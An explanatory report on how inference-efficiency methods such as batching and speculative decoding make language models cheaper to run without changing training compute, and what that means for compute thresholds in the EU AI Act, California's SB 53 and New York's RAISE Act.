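# Inference efficiency and the limits of training-compute thresholds in AI governance

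## What does it mean to run a model more efficiently, and why might compute rules miss it?

Under a training-compute threshold, extra legal requirements apply to an AI model or its developer once the model's training uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set one at 10^26. Inference efficiency concerns the stage after training, when someone runs the finished model to produce text, code or other output. Engineers keep finding ways to make that output cheaper, and many of these methods leave the amount of training computation unchanged. A model can therefore stay on the same side of the threshold while becoming much cheaper to use. Researchers disagree about how much this should worry regulators.

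### Training a model and running it

A large language model consists of numbers called weights or parameters, often tens or hundreds of billions of them. It processes and produces text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. For each token, the chip multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the text and adds up the results. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A token takes about two FLOP per weight, one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 70 billion weights needs about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

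In training, developers run the model over a large body of text and adjust its weights so that it predicts the next token better. This takes about six FLOP per weight per token, because working out the adjustments takes roughly twice as much computation as making the prediction. Using this rule of thumb, Patel and Singh (2026) estimate in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that training Meta's Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat below the European threshold. Inference means running the trained model with its weights fixed. By the same arithmetic, Llama 3 70B would have to process about 45 trillion tokens during inference to use as many FLOP as it did in training, and none of the inference FLOP count toward the training total.

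*AI*, Gschwind's article in the computing magazine ACM Queue, describes the two phases of inference. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Serving software stores intermediate results in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing the earlier text at every step, and this cache grows with the length of the text.

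The two phases strain different parts of the chip. Prefill applies each weight to every token of the prompt, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each weight it reads from memory. Decode applies each weight to a single token, then fetches all the weights again for the next one. Reading 64 bits from memory outside the processor takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, according to Patel and Singh, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on those bits. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) measured graphics processors (GPUs), the usual chips for this work, and found that arithmetic speed limits prefill and that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its memory, limits decode.

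### How much arithmetic stands idle

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a model that fits on one chip and handles short texts. A chip can read memory and calculate at the same time, so one decode step lasts as long as the slower of the two jobs:

time per step = max( p × N / B , 2 × N × b / C )

N is the number of weights, p the number of bytes per weight, B the memory bandwidth, and C the number of operations per second. The batch size, b, is the number of requests the chip processes in one pass. The left term is the time taken to read the weights, and the right term is the time taken to do the arithmetic.

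A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes, which fits on a single NVIDIA H100 chip. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 80 gigabytes of memory, a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and 3,958 trillion eight-bit operations per second. The last figure assumes sparsity, a regular pattern of zeros that the chip can skip, and the datasheet gives half that, about 2 × 10^15, for ordinary calculations. For each token in a single request, the chip takes about 21 milliseconds to read the weights and about 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. It therefore produces about 48 tokens a second, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

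A second request adds almost no time, because the chip reads the weights once and uses them for both. The same holds for each further request until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. In Erdil's formula, that happens at a batch size of p × C / 2B, which is about 300 for this chip. At Erdil's assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an H100, a million tokens cost about $11.60 at batch size 1 and about 4 cents at batch size 300. The model, the chip and the FLOP per token are the same in both cases, but at batch size 300 each reading of the weights produces 300 tokens instead of one.

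No operator would get all of that gain from one chip. The weights fill 70 of its 80 gigabytes, and every request also needs its own key-value cache. Patel and Singh put the cache for Llama 3 70B at 1.3 gigabytes for a text of about 4,000 tokens, with two bytes per stored value, so about seven caches fit in the remaining space. Operators get around this by spreading a model over several chips, but the chips then lose time exchanging results. The caches must also be read at every step, and requests can't share them as they share the weights. Patel and Singh therefore argue that attention, the part of the model that uses the earlier text, stays limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size.

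Large batches also use up idle arithmetic capacity, so an operator with full batches has much less of it to exploit than the example suggests. In *SPAD* (2025), a design study for specialised inference chips, decode became more sensitive to arithmetic capacity as the batch grew, and at batch size 256 the proposed decode chips were slower than modelled H100s.

Batch size affects how quickly each user gets a response. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), a benchmark report from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, compares a large batch to a city bus, which is slow but cheap per passenger, and a small batch to a race car, which is fast but expensive. The report uses this tradeoff to explain Anthropic's "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6, which gave customers the same model at about 2.5 times the speed for roughly 6 to 12 times the price, without new hardware. So the cost of a token,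 even for one model on one chip, depends on how long the customer will wait.

Most methods for making inference more efficient use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. In speculative decoding, a faster draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass. Parallel decoding generates several tokens per step. Better serving software keeps batches full and caches compact. All of these methods produce more tokens each time the weights are read, and some use extra FLOP to do it, since the main model also checks drafted tokens that it then rejects. Such methods can help more with models that reason at length before they answer. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) reports that a larger share of the time in reasoning workloads goes to decode, where much of a chip's arithmetic capacity can go unused even while the user waits.

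### Cheaper output, longer thinking and altered models

Discussions of "inference" in AI policy run together three developments that affect a training count in different ways.

Serving efficiency is output per dollar, or per chip, from a given set of trained weights. An operator can raise it by running the same model better, which changes neither the weights nor the amount of compute counted as training.

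Inference scaling is the practice of using more computation on each task, through longer reasoning or repeated attempts, to get better answers. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) identifies OpenAI's o1 as the model that brought the practice to prominence. OpenAI's chart showed o1's scores on a hard mathematics test rising with the computation used to answer. Users can also choose how much computation to use on each task, such as a thousand times more for a hard proof than for a simple question. Serving efficiency lowers the cost of each token, while inference scaling raises the number of tokens per task. If a provider halves the cost per token and doubles the number of tokens, the bill for the task stays the same, so nobody could detect either change from the bill.

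Ord also distinguishes inference for customers at deployment from inference during training, where a developer runs a model to produce training data for the next one. A lower cost per token helps with both. In the second case, a new training run follows, and at least that run has its own compute count.

Some changes that make output cheaper alter the model itself and need training:

- Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student is cheaper to run, and its own training run can be small. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* points out that current policies typically count only the student's run and leave out the teacher's.
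- Mixture-of-experts designs divide a model into parts and send each token through a few of them. Mixtral 8×7B, in Patel and Singh's table, has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion per token. A developer has to choose the design before training, and it reduces the arithmetic of training as well as of running.
- Added prediction heads let a model propose several future tokens at once. Patel and colleagues note that developers have to train them alongside the main model.

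The training count does include some of the compute used for these, though it may include too little. The line between these and serving efficiency is not always clear. Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, often requires no further training, as Gschwind explains, but developers can also train a model to tolerate it. (The one-byte weights in the example are already quantized, since developers commonly store weights in two bytes.) Speculative decoding uses a drafter, which is usually a separate small model that someone had to train, though the main model keeps its weights. It is therefore safest to say that serving gains leave the training count unchanged or nearly so.

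### The blind-spot argument

The case that compute rules overlook these gains runs as follows.

1. Laws on advanced AI pick out models by the computation used to train them and do not count the computation used to run them.
2. Improvements in serving make the output of a trained model much cheaper and leave its training count unchanged or nearly so.
3. Cheaper tokens buy more: longer reasoning on each task, or more copies of the model at work at once.
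4. More reasoning or more copies mean more capability or more risk.
5. The training count therefore understates what developers and users have actually deployed.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the AI Act, the revoked US order and the UK's non-statutory code of practice, and found that all three use training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) described AI-specific thresholds as based primarily on the cost of training. Some rules add other tests, and Ord mentions that California's law also uses a developer's revenue.

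Anyone with the chips can also confirm by measurement that serving gains are large, but exactly how large is still an open question. Gains from different methods overlap because they use the same idle arithmetic capacity, and falling token prices also reflect newer chips and smaller models trained from scratch. Policy research has hardly studied serving efficiency. Most papers that raise concerns about inference and thresholds discuss inference scaling and take the falling cost of tokens for granted. Ansari considered "speculative-decoding draft-model accounting" for a list of possible governance mechanisms but dropped it after finding at most one academic source and no commercial product.

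Whether cheaper tokens lead to more reasoning or more copies depends partly on customers, who may keep the savings instead. An operator with a fixed stock of chips must also divide any efficiency gain between the two uses. A tenfold improvement allows ten times as many copies, ten times as much reasoning in each, or a little over three times as much of both. Ord similarly calculates that a hundredfold increase in inference per task cuts the number of simultaneous copies by a factor of 100. An earlier version of Ord's essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), suggested that leading labs might already have 100 times the effective compute of the first data centres that served GPT-4. That estimate combines the effects of bigger data centres and better algorithms, so we can learn little from it about serving efficiency alone.

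Most of the dispute is about how far extra inference raises capability or risk. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi argues that a developer can reach the frontier by using heavy inference with a model below the threshold, and cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as an example. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) finds diminishing returns and concludes that thresholds remain workable. Running more copies of a model raises a separate issue, because a thousand copies may do a thousand times as much work, including harmful work, even if no copy can solve a harder problem than before.

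One can accept all of this and still reject the conclusion, depending on what the compute count is for. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) treats it as a measure of impact and warns that policymakers who omit inference "risk underestimating a model's real-world impact". Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend it as a way to identify models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. A filter used this way does not have to measure deployment. It fails only if cheap inference makes a model it let through dangerous, or if scrutiny of the models it caught considers only what they could do when tokens were expensive.

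## What do today's laws count?

Whether a model meets a training-compute threshold depends on which computation counts. The European Union has the most detailed rules, with guidelines from the European Commission, its executive body, explaining how to count compute towards the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. California and New York set a higher threshold and add a test of the developer's revenue. All three jurisdictions count training compute and exclude the compute used when customers run the finished model. But developers also run models to train them, which makes the boundary between training and use harder to draw.

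### The European presumption

Among model providers, the EU AI Act places the heaviest duties on those whose models it classes as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the official text as at 27 July 2026, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

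Providers have to estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts. If they expect to cross the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If not, they should keep tracking the total for as long as the model is in use, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

A provider can contest the presumption. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission treats this as a moving standard, so a model can pass 10^25 FLOP and still not meet it. The provider bears the burden of proof and should submit benchmark results and details such as the number of parameters, expected tool use and expected context length. The guidelines don't set how much computation the model may use for each answer in those benchmarks,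 although o1's scores rose when it used more. Two providers could therefore submit quite different scores for equally capable weights.

### What goes into the sum

Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, covers work that developers do to make a model more capable "prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Ordinary inference is therefore not counted, however much of it there is. The Commission's general rule is that providers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". Read alone, that rule might seem to include long reasoning for a customer, since it improves the answer, but the words "prior to deployment" in the recital weigh strongly against that reading.

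If a developer trains a model on synthetic data that the public can't access, the inference used to generate that data counts towards the training total, even for output the developer discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and all 100 count. At 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, a model with 70 billion weights uses about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens, or 1.4 per cent of the threshold. A developer who keeps one token in ten would need 14 per cent of the threshold to get a trillion usable tokens.

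Better serving software lowers the cost of this data but not its contribution to the sum. One of the Commission's two methods of estimation shows why:

C = N × L × H × U

Total computation (C) is the number of chips (N) multiplied by the time they run (L), their peak speed (H), and the share of that speed they actually use (U). If a new serving engine doubles U and so halves L, C stays the same. Speculative decoding could even raise C a little, because rejected drafts also take computation.

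Whether computation counts is less clear when a provider serves customers first and trains on the conversations later, because the guidelines don't address this case. The model's answers are then synthetic data that the public can't access, so on a literal reading the computation used to generate them counts. But the provider would have used that computation anyway to answer the customers.

They do list computation that providers may leave out:

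- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work;
- experiments that help only through the lessons people draw from them;
- training the parent model used in distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's output during training;
- recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

The exclusion for parent models only partly supports Epoch AI's complaint about distillation, because the student model's compute total still includes the compute the teacher used to generate private training data.

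The sum is also fairly rough. The Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30 per cent, and it counts every operation equally regardless of numerical precision, so an eight-bit operation counts as much as a sixteen-bit one. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

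### When another company modifies the model

The European Commission treats a model as the same model whatever the original provider does to it after the main training run begins, including quantising it. The duty to assess systemic risk continues for as long as the model is on the market. If a model is already above the compute threshold, its provider therefore can't treat a much cheaper version as a new product free of existing obligations. However, the Commission's guidelines don't list a fall in the cost of output as a reason to reassess the risk.

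A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the original model already had systemic-risk status, the new provider also takes on that status and its duties.

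Llama 3 70B took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Another company that trained it further would become a provider after using more than a third of that amount, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is enough for about 5 trillion more tokens. A developer who builds on existing weights adds the computation used to train them to its own, so the total at that point would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the 10^25 threshold for the systemic-risk class. The modified model would cross that threshold after about 8.8 trillion extra tokens in total.

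The limit drops sharply when the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it. For a model without systemic-risk status, the limit is then a third of 10^23 FLOP, where 10^23 FLOP is the level at which the Commission generally starts to treat a text-generating model as general-purpose. A company would reach that limit after training a model of the same size on about 80 billion tokens. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the one-third criterion at present and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

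### Designation on other grounds

The Commission can also designate a model that has never reached 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria are in an annex to the Act, reproduced in SpringLex's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* (2024). As adopted in 2024, they include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data set and the computation used for training. They also cover the model's types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy and scalability, the tools it can use, its reach in the EU market and its number of registered end users. A model's reach is presumed to give it a high market impact when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

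If cheaper serving lowers prices and attracts more business customers, a model may reach the 10,000 mark with no further training. But this is a crude measure of use because it counts customers, not tokens, so a firm that runs ten thousand copies of a model counts once. The criterion on autonomy and tools better reflects how people use a model, and the AI Act Service Desk notes that these factors can be decisive in a designation.

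The Commission appears not to have designated any model on grounds other than compute. No official source records such a decision or confirms unofficial reports of designations in May 2026. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "Very Large Online Search Engine", but under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms and search engines.

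The 10^25 threshold hasn't changed either. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it "when necessary" in light of developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". That wording isn't limited to improvements in training, so the Commission could cite gains in inference efficiency as a reason for a change. It can make the change by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act.

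So far the pressure has mostly been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to spare local firms, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026 and gave work on the systemic-risk criteria lower priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The official text at the end of July kept the old figure, and Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), from late November, reports no change.

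Enforcement, by contrast, has begun. The duties have applied since August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act but not the duties for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe explains.

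In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. The signatories of an open letter summarised by Uuk object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute. That would take staff, and the safety unit of the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, had only about 40 people in the autumn. They would first have to learn of any dispute over what counts towards the compute total.

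### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining frontier model* that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good output. The statute also counts "other material modifications" the developer makes. It covers both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer couldn't stay under the threshold by training in integer arithmetic.

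The fuller duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. Cheaper inference could affect the revenue test indirectly, if lower prices attract enough business to raise a developer's revenue. The test has no effect on models trained with less than 10^26 operations.

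SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data. Generating answers is part of reinforcement learning, so the statute arguably covers that computation. A developer who generates a data set beforehand and then fine-tunes on it has a better case for not counting the computation used to generate it. In Europe, that computation would count unless the data were public.

From 1 January 2027, the statute requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether and how to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department can't change the definitions itself, but it could tell the legislature that a count of training operations no longer identifies the right models.

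New York's RAISE Act, in the amended version signed in March 2026, uses the same 10^26 threshold and revenue test, according to Rijo. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that Illinois has a similar framework inspired by SB 53. Its definitions may still differ, so a developer near the threshold would need to check the Illinois statute before assuming that California's way of counting compute applies there.

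US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, came before all of these. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Line for training | Also in the count | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Fine-tuning, private synthetic data, training of any earlier weights the model builds on | None |
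| California, SB 53 | In force | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | More than $500 million a year, for the fuller duties |
| New York, RAISE Act | Amended version signed March 2026 | 10^26 operations | Depends on the wording of the amended statute | $500 million a year |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | No additions listed | None |

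The American threshold is ten times the European one, which affects how many models each covers. Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP in June 2025, and far fewer are above 10^26, according to Rijo. A 2026 dispute over a US federal bill concerns the same tenfold difference.

### Four ways to make output cheaper

Suppose the developer of Llama 3 70B, which was trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, wants to produce the model's output at lower cost. The simplest case is a new serving engine, which updates no weights and so adds nothing to the compute counted under EU or California law. Running the model many times to test the engine doesn't add to the count either, because those runs are diagnostic work. In Europe, the engine could affect the model's status only if it attracted more users and the Commission then chose to designate the model.

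A separately trained draft model is harder to classify, because the European Commission doesn't mention drafters. The best argument for not counting its training is that a drafter makes the main model faster but not more capable, so the training falls outside the general rule. A drafter also looks like an auxiliary model, though it helps to run a model, while the Commission's two examples, value functions and reward models, help to train one. Under SB 53 the drafter probably doesn't count either, since training it doesn't modify the main model.

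The answer makes very little difference for the main model. Training a drafter with one billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 1.4 per cent of the main model's training compute and far inside the 30 per cent margin for estimates. A drafter twice that size would pass 10^23 FLOP, and the Commission might then regard it as a general-purpose model in its own right. The guidelines also give no example to show whether a provider places a drafter on the market when customers receive only the main model's text.

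Training added prediction heads is more likely to count. The Commission includes any computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, so training the heads together with the rest of the model clearly counts. If the developer instead freezes the finished model and trains only the heads, the answer depends on whether the heads are part of "the model", which the guidelines don't specify, and in California on whether adding them is a "material" modification. The amounts are again small. Running the frozen model over 10 billion tokens to train the heads would take about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, plus the compute needed to update the heads.

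Retraining the whole model to write several tokens in parallel changes its weights, so this computation counts. Retraining on a trillion tokens would take 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP and bring the European total to about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer would add the same amount to the California total, which would still be far below the state's threshold.

If another company did the retraining, it would use about 7 per cent of the original computation, well below the one-third threshold, so it probably wouldn't become the provider in Europe. This is arguable, because the threshold is only indicative and the Commission takes its approach from EU product guidance. Under that guidance, a product may count as new after an overhaul meant to change its "original performance", and speed is a kind of performance. However, the Commission's own test refers to generality, capabilities and systemic risk, and the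 Commission doesn't explain whether writing the same answers faster is a change in capability.

Retraining by the original developer would change the model's legal class only if the first run had ended just below the threshold. A model of the same size whose first run used 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP would cross 10^25 after about half a trillion more tokens.

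## How does speculative decoding make the same model cheaper to run?

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic capacity that sits idle during decode. Each token the small drafter guesses correctly saves the main model a pass. The arithmetic wasted on wrong guesses adds almost nothing to the running cost, as long as that capacity would otherwise have gone unused.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias at Google Research described the method in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022). Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind developed it independently in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) and applied it to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Both groups built on the observation that some tokens are much easier to predict than others. Even a tiny model can usually finish a stock phrase of computer code. In one example from Leviathan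 and colleagues, a drafter with 6 million weights helped a model with 97 million write a 38-token sentence in nine passes instead of 38.

### One round of drafting and checking

The algorithm repeats the following round until the answer is complete.

1. The drafter writes k tokens, one after another. At each position it also reports q, the probability it gave to every token it could have written there.
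2. The main model processes the k drafted tokens in one pass. It can handle them all at once because they already exist, like the tokens of a prompt. The pass yields the main model's own probabilities, p, for each of the k positions and for the position after them.
3. The serving software goes through the draft from left to right and keeps each token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). If the main model thinks a token at least as likely as the drafter did, the token always stays.
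4. At the first rejection, the software discards that token and everything after it. It then draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q. That is, it subtracts q from p for every possible token, sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
5. If all k tokens pass, the software draws one extra token from p at the last position.

Each round therefore produces between 1 and k + 1 tokens, so the main model never needs more passes than in ordinary decoding.

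The rule for keeping tokens involves chance because a language model usually picks its next token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. The software therefore has to reproduce the whole distribution, and it can't do that by checking drafted tokens against a single "right" answer. If the next word can only be "cat", "dog" or "fish", for example, the software has to produce each word as often as the model would on its own.

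| Next word | Main model, p | Drafter, q | Drafted and kept | Drawn after a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| dog | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| fish | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Suppose the drafter produces "cat" 70% of the time, but the main model would produce it only 50% of the time. The software keeps five in seven of the "cat" drafts, which brings "cat" down to 50%. It replaces the rejected drafts, a fifth of all cases, with words the drafter produces too rarely. Each word then appears with the probability the main model gives it.

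The general proof adds the probabilities of the two ways a token x can reach the output. The software can keep x as a draft, which has probability q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)). It can also reject a draft and choose x as the replacement. If S is the sum of min(p, q) over all tokens, a rejection has probability 1 − S, and the replacement is then x with probability (p(x) − min(p(x), q(x))) / (1 − S). The product of these is p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)). Adding min(p(x), q(x)) gives p(x), the main model's own probability for x.

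The proof holds however good or bad the drafter is. A bad drafter slows the system down, but the output still follows the main model's distribution. Chen and colleagues confirmed this on a programming test, where Chinchilla solved 45.1 per cent of the tasks with ordinary decoding and 47.0 per cent with speculation, a difference they attributed to chance. This helps regulators, because safety tests of the main model remain valid for the faster service.

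Real chips add some noise. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, found that outputs differed with and without speculation even when the software always took the most likely token. But outputs also varied with batch size alone. Without any speculation, the average answer to one set of prompts ranged from 674 to 737 tokens across batch sizes. They attribute this to rounding in the chip's parallel arithmetic. Deliberately "lossy" versions, such as the one in *Margins, Not Windows* (2026), are a more serious exception because they give up the exactness guarantee. An operator who uses one is no longer offering quite the same model, so earlier test results may not apply.

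### Less time, more arithmetic

The gain depends mainly on the acceptance rate, α, which is the probability that the main model keeps a drafted token. In the example with three words it is 0.8, the sum of the "drafted and kept" column. Leviathan and colleagues assume for simplicity that α is the same at every position and that each acceptance is independent of the others. A round always yields one token. It yields a second if the first draft passes, which has probability α, a third if the first two pass, with probability α², and so on:

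tokens per pass = 1 + α + α² + … + α^k = (1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.8 and k = 4, that comes to 3.36 tokens per pass. Drafting each token takes a fraction c of the time of a main-model pass, so a round takes as long as 1 + kc main-model passes. At c = 0.05, a round takes 1.2 times as long as an ordinary pass, so the output arrives 3.36 / 1.2, or about 2.8, times as fast. This assumes the main model can check five positions in the time it normally takes to process one, which is realistic when the chip's arithmetic units are mostly idle.

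Speculative decoding doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. The main model does a full token's worth of FLOP at all k + 1 positions, including those whose tokens the software then discards. If each drafted token takes another 5 per cent of the main model's FLOP per token, a round uses 5.2 times the FLOP of an ordinary token and produces 3.36 tokens. Each token therefore requires about 1.55 times as many FLOP as before.

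Under the same assumptions as in the earlier example, speculative decoding would raise the output of Llama 3 70B on a single H100 from 48 to about 134 tokens a second. The cost of a million tokens would fall by 64 per cent, from $11.60 to about $4.14, while the FLOP per token would rise by 55 per cent, from 1.4 × 10^11 to about 2.2 × 10^11. A regulator who counted inference FLOP would therefore record an increase even though the model had become cheaper to run. If the law capped a service's FLOP, its operator would have a reason to turn speculative decoding off and serve the same answers at higher cost.

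The direction of the error even depends on how the regulator counts compute. Suppose a regulator applied the European Commission's formula for training compute to inference and assumed that the chips always ran at the same share of their peak speed. The running time per token falls by 64 per cent, so the estimate would fall by the same proportion. To get the right answer, the regulator would have to know that the share had more than quadrupled.

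EU law already counts the compute used to generate private training data, but speculative decoding adds little to it in absolute terms. Generating a trillion tokens with the 70-billion-weight model would use 2.2 per cent of the 10^25 threshold with this drafter, instead of 1.4 per cent without it.

An operator can trade computation against speed by changing the length of the draft. Leviathan and colleagues calculated the effect for a drafter that takes no time or compute to run. At α = 0.8, drafting two tokens gives 2.44 times the speed for 1.23 times the FLOP, while drafting five gives 3.69 times the speed for 1.63 times the FLOP. A more accurate drafter improves both figures. At α = 0.9, drafting ten tokens gives 6.86 times the speed for 1.60 times the FLOP.

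Speculative decoding saves less when the server is busy. In Erdil's simplified formula, an H100 running this model has spare arithmetic capacity up to a batch size of about 300. With a four-token draft, each request takes up five positions in every pass, so the spare capacity runs out at a batch size of about 60, and checking the draft takes extra time beyond that. By the same formula, the gain shrinks to about 1.8 times at a batch size of 100 and disappears just below 190. At 300, speculative decoding would produce only 0.65 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding. Once the arithmetic units are full, cost rises with FLOP, so speculative decoding can lower cost while using more FLOP only when some arithmetic capacity would otherwise go unused.

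### Where the drafts come from

In the original method, the drafter is a separate small model. Leviathan and colleagues used existing models without further training. On a translation task, a drafter with 77 million weights sped up T5-XXL, which has 11 billion, by 3.4 times when the software always took the most likely token. A drafter with 800 million weights predicted tokens more accurately (α was 0.82 rather than 0.75) but was so much slower that the speedup fell to 1.7 times. Chen and colleagues trained a drafter specifically for Chinchilla. It had 4 billion weights in only eight layers, which let it generate a token in 1.8 milliseconds on the same 16 chips, compared with 14.1 milliseconds for the main model. The speedup ranged from 1.92 to 2.46 times and was largest on code.

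A separate drafter needs new training unless the model's family includes a small member with the same vocabulary. The drafter must also be small relative to the main model. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a drafter with about 1 billion weights took an eighth as long per pass as a 70-billion-weight Llama 3, while a 0.6-billion-weight drafter took about three-eighths as long as an 8-billion-weight Qwen3. The gain was much smaller with the second pair, even though the drafter's guesses were at least as good.

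N-gram lookup needs no drafter model. The software searches the text so far for an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and, if it finds one, proposes the tokens that followed. This takes no training and almost no computation, and it works well when the output repeats the input, as in code editing. Liu and colleagues found that, for requests with a lot of such repetition, lookup beat a trained drafter at every batch size they tried, but it did worse on most other text.

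EAGLE-3 is a small add-on to the main model, with one main layer of its own. It drafts tokens from the main model's internal states, which contain hints about later tokens. Someone has to train it after the main model is finished, and its training doesn't cover everything the main model can produce. To save time, EAGLE-3 drafters usually use only about 32,000 of the tokens in the main model's vocabulary. *SPEED-Bench* (Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) found that about 22 per cent of the tokens in its multilingual test were missing from that shortened vocabulary. With Llama 3.3 70B, EAGLE-3 produced an average of 3.00 tokens per pass on code and 1.71 on multilingual text. *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) had already reported a 2.81-fold gain on one task for EAGLE, the predecessor of EAGLE-3, with Vicuna-33B, an older open-weight model.

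In multi-token prediction, the developer builds the drafting heads into the main model and trains them together. Recent models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-Next have these heads. Training them early seems to help, since Abramovich and colleagues measured 2.81 tokens per pass on Qwen3-Next with the built-in heads and 2.36 with EAGLE-3. But a developer may not release all the heads. The published weights of GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model, include only the first head, so the software has to reuse it for later positions. Liu and colleagues found that the acceptance rate then fell from 0.92 for the first drafted token to 0.68 for the second and 0.38 for the third.

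Most drafters still generate their guesses one at a time. DFlash generates the whole draft in one step with a small diffusion model (a type that fills in many blank positions at once), so a longer draft takes hardly any more time. Like EAGLE-3, it uses the main model's internal states and has to be trained for that model.

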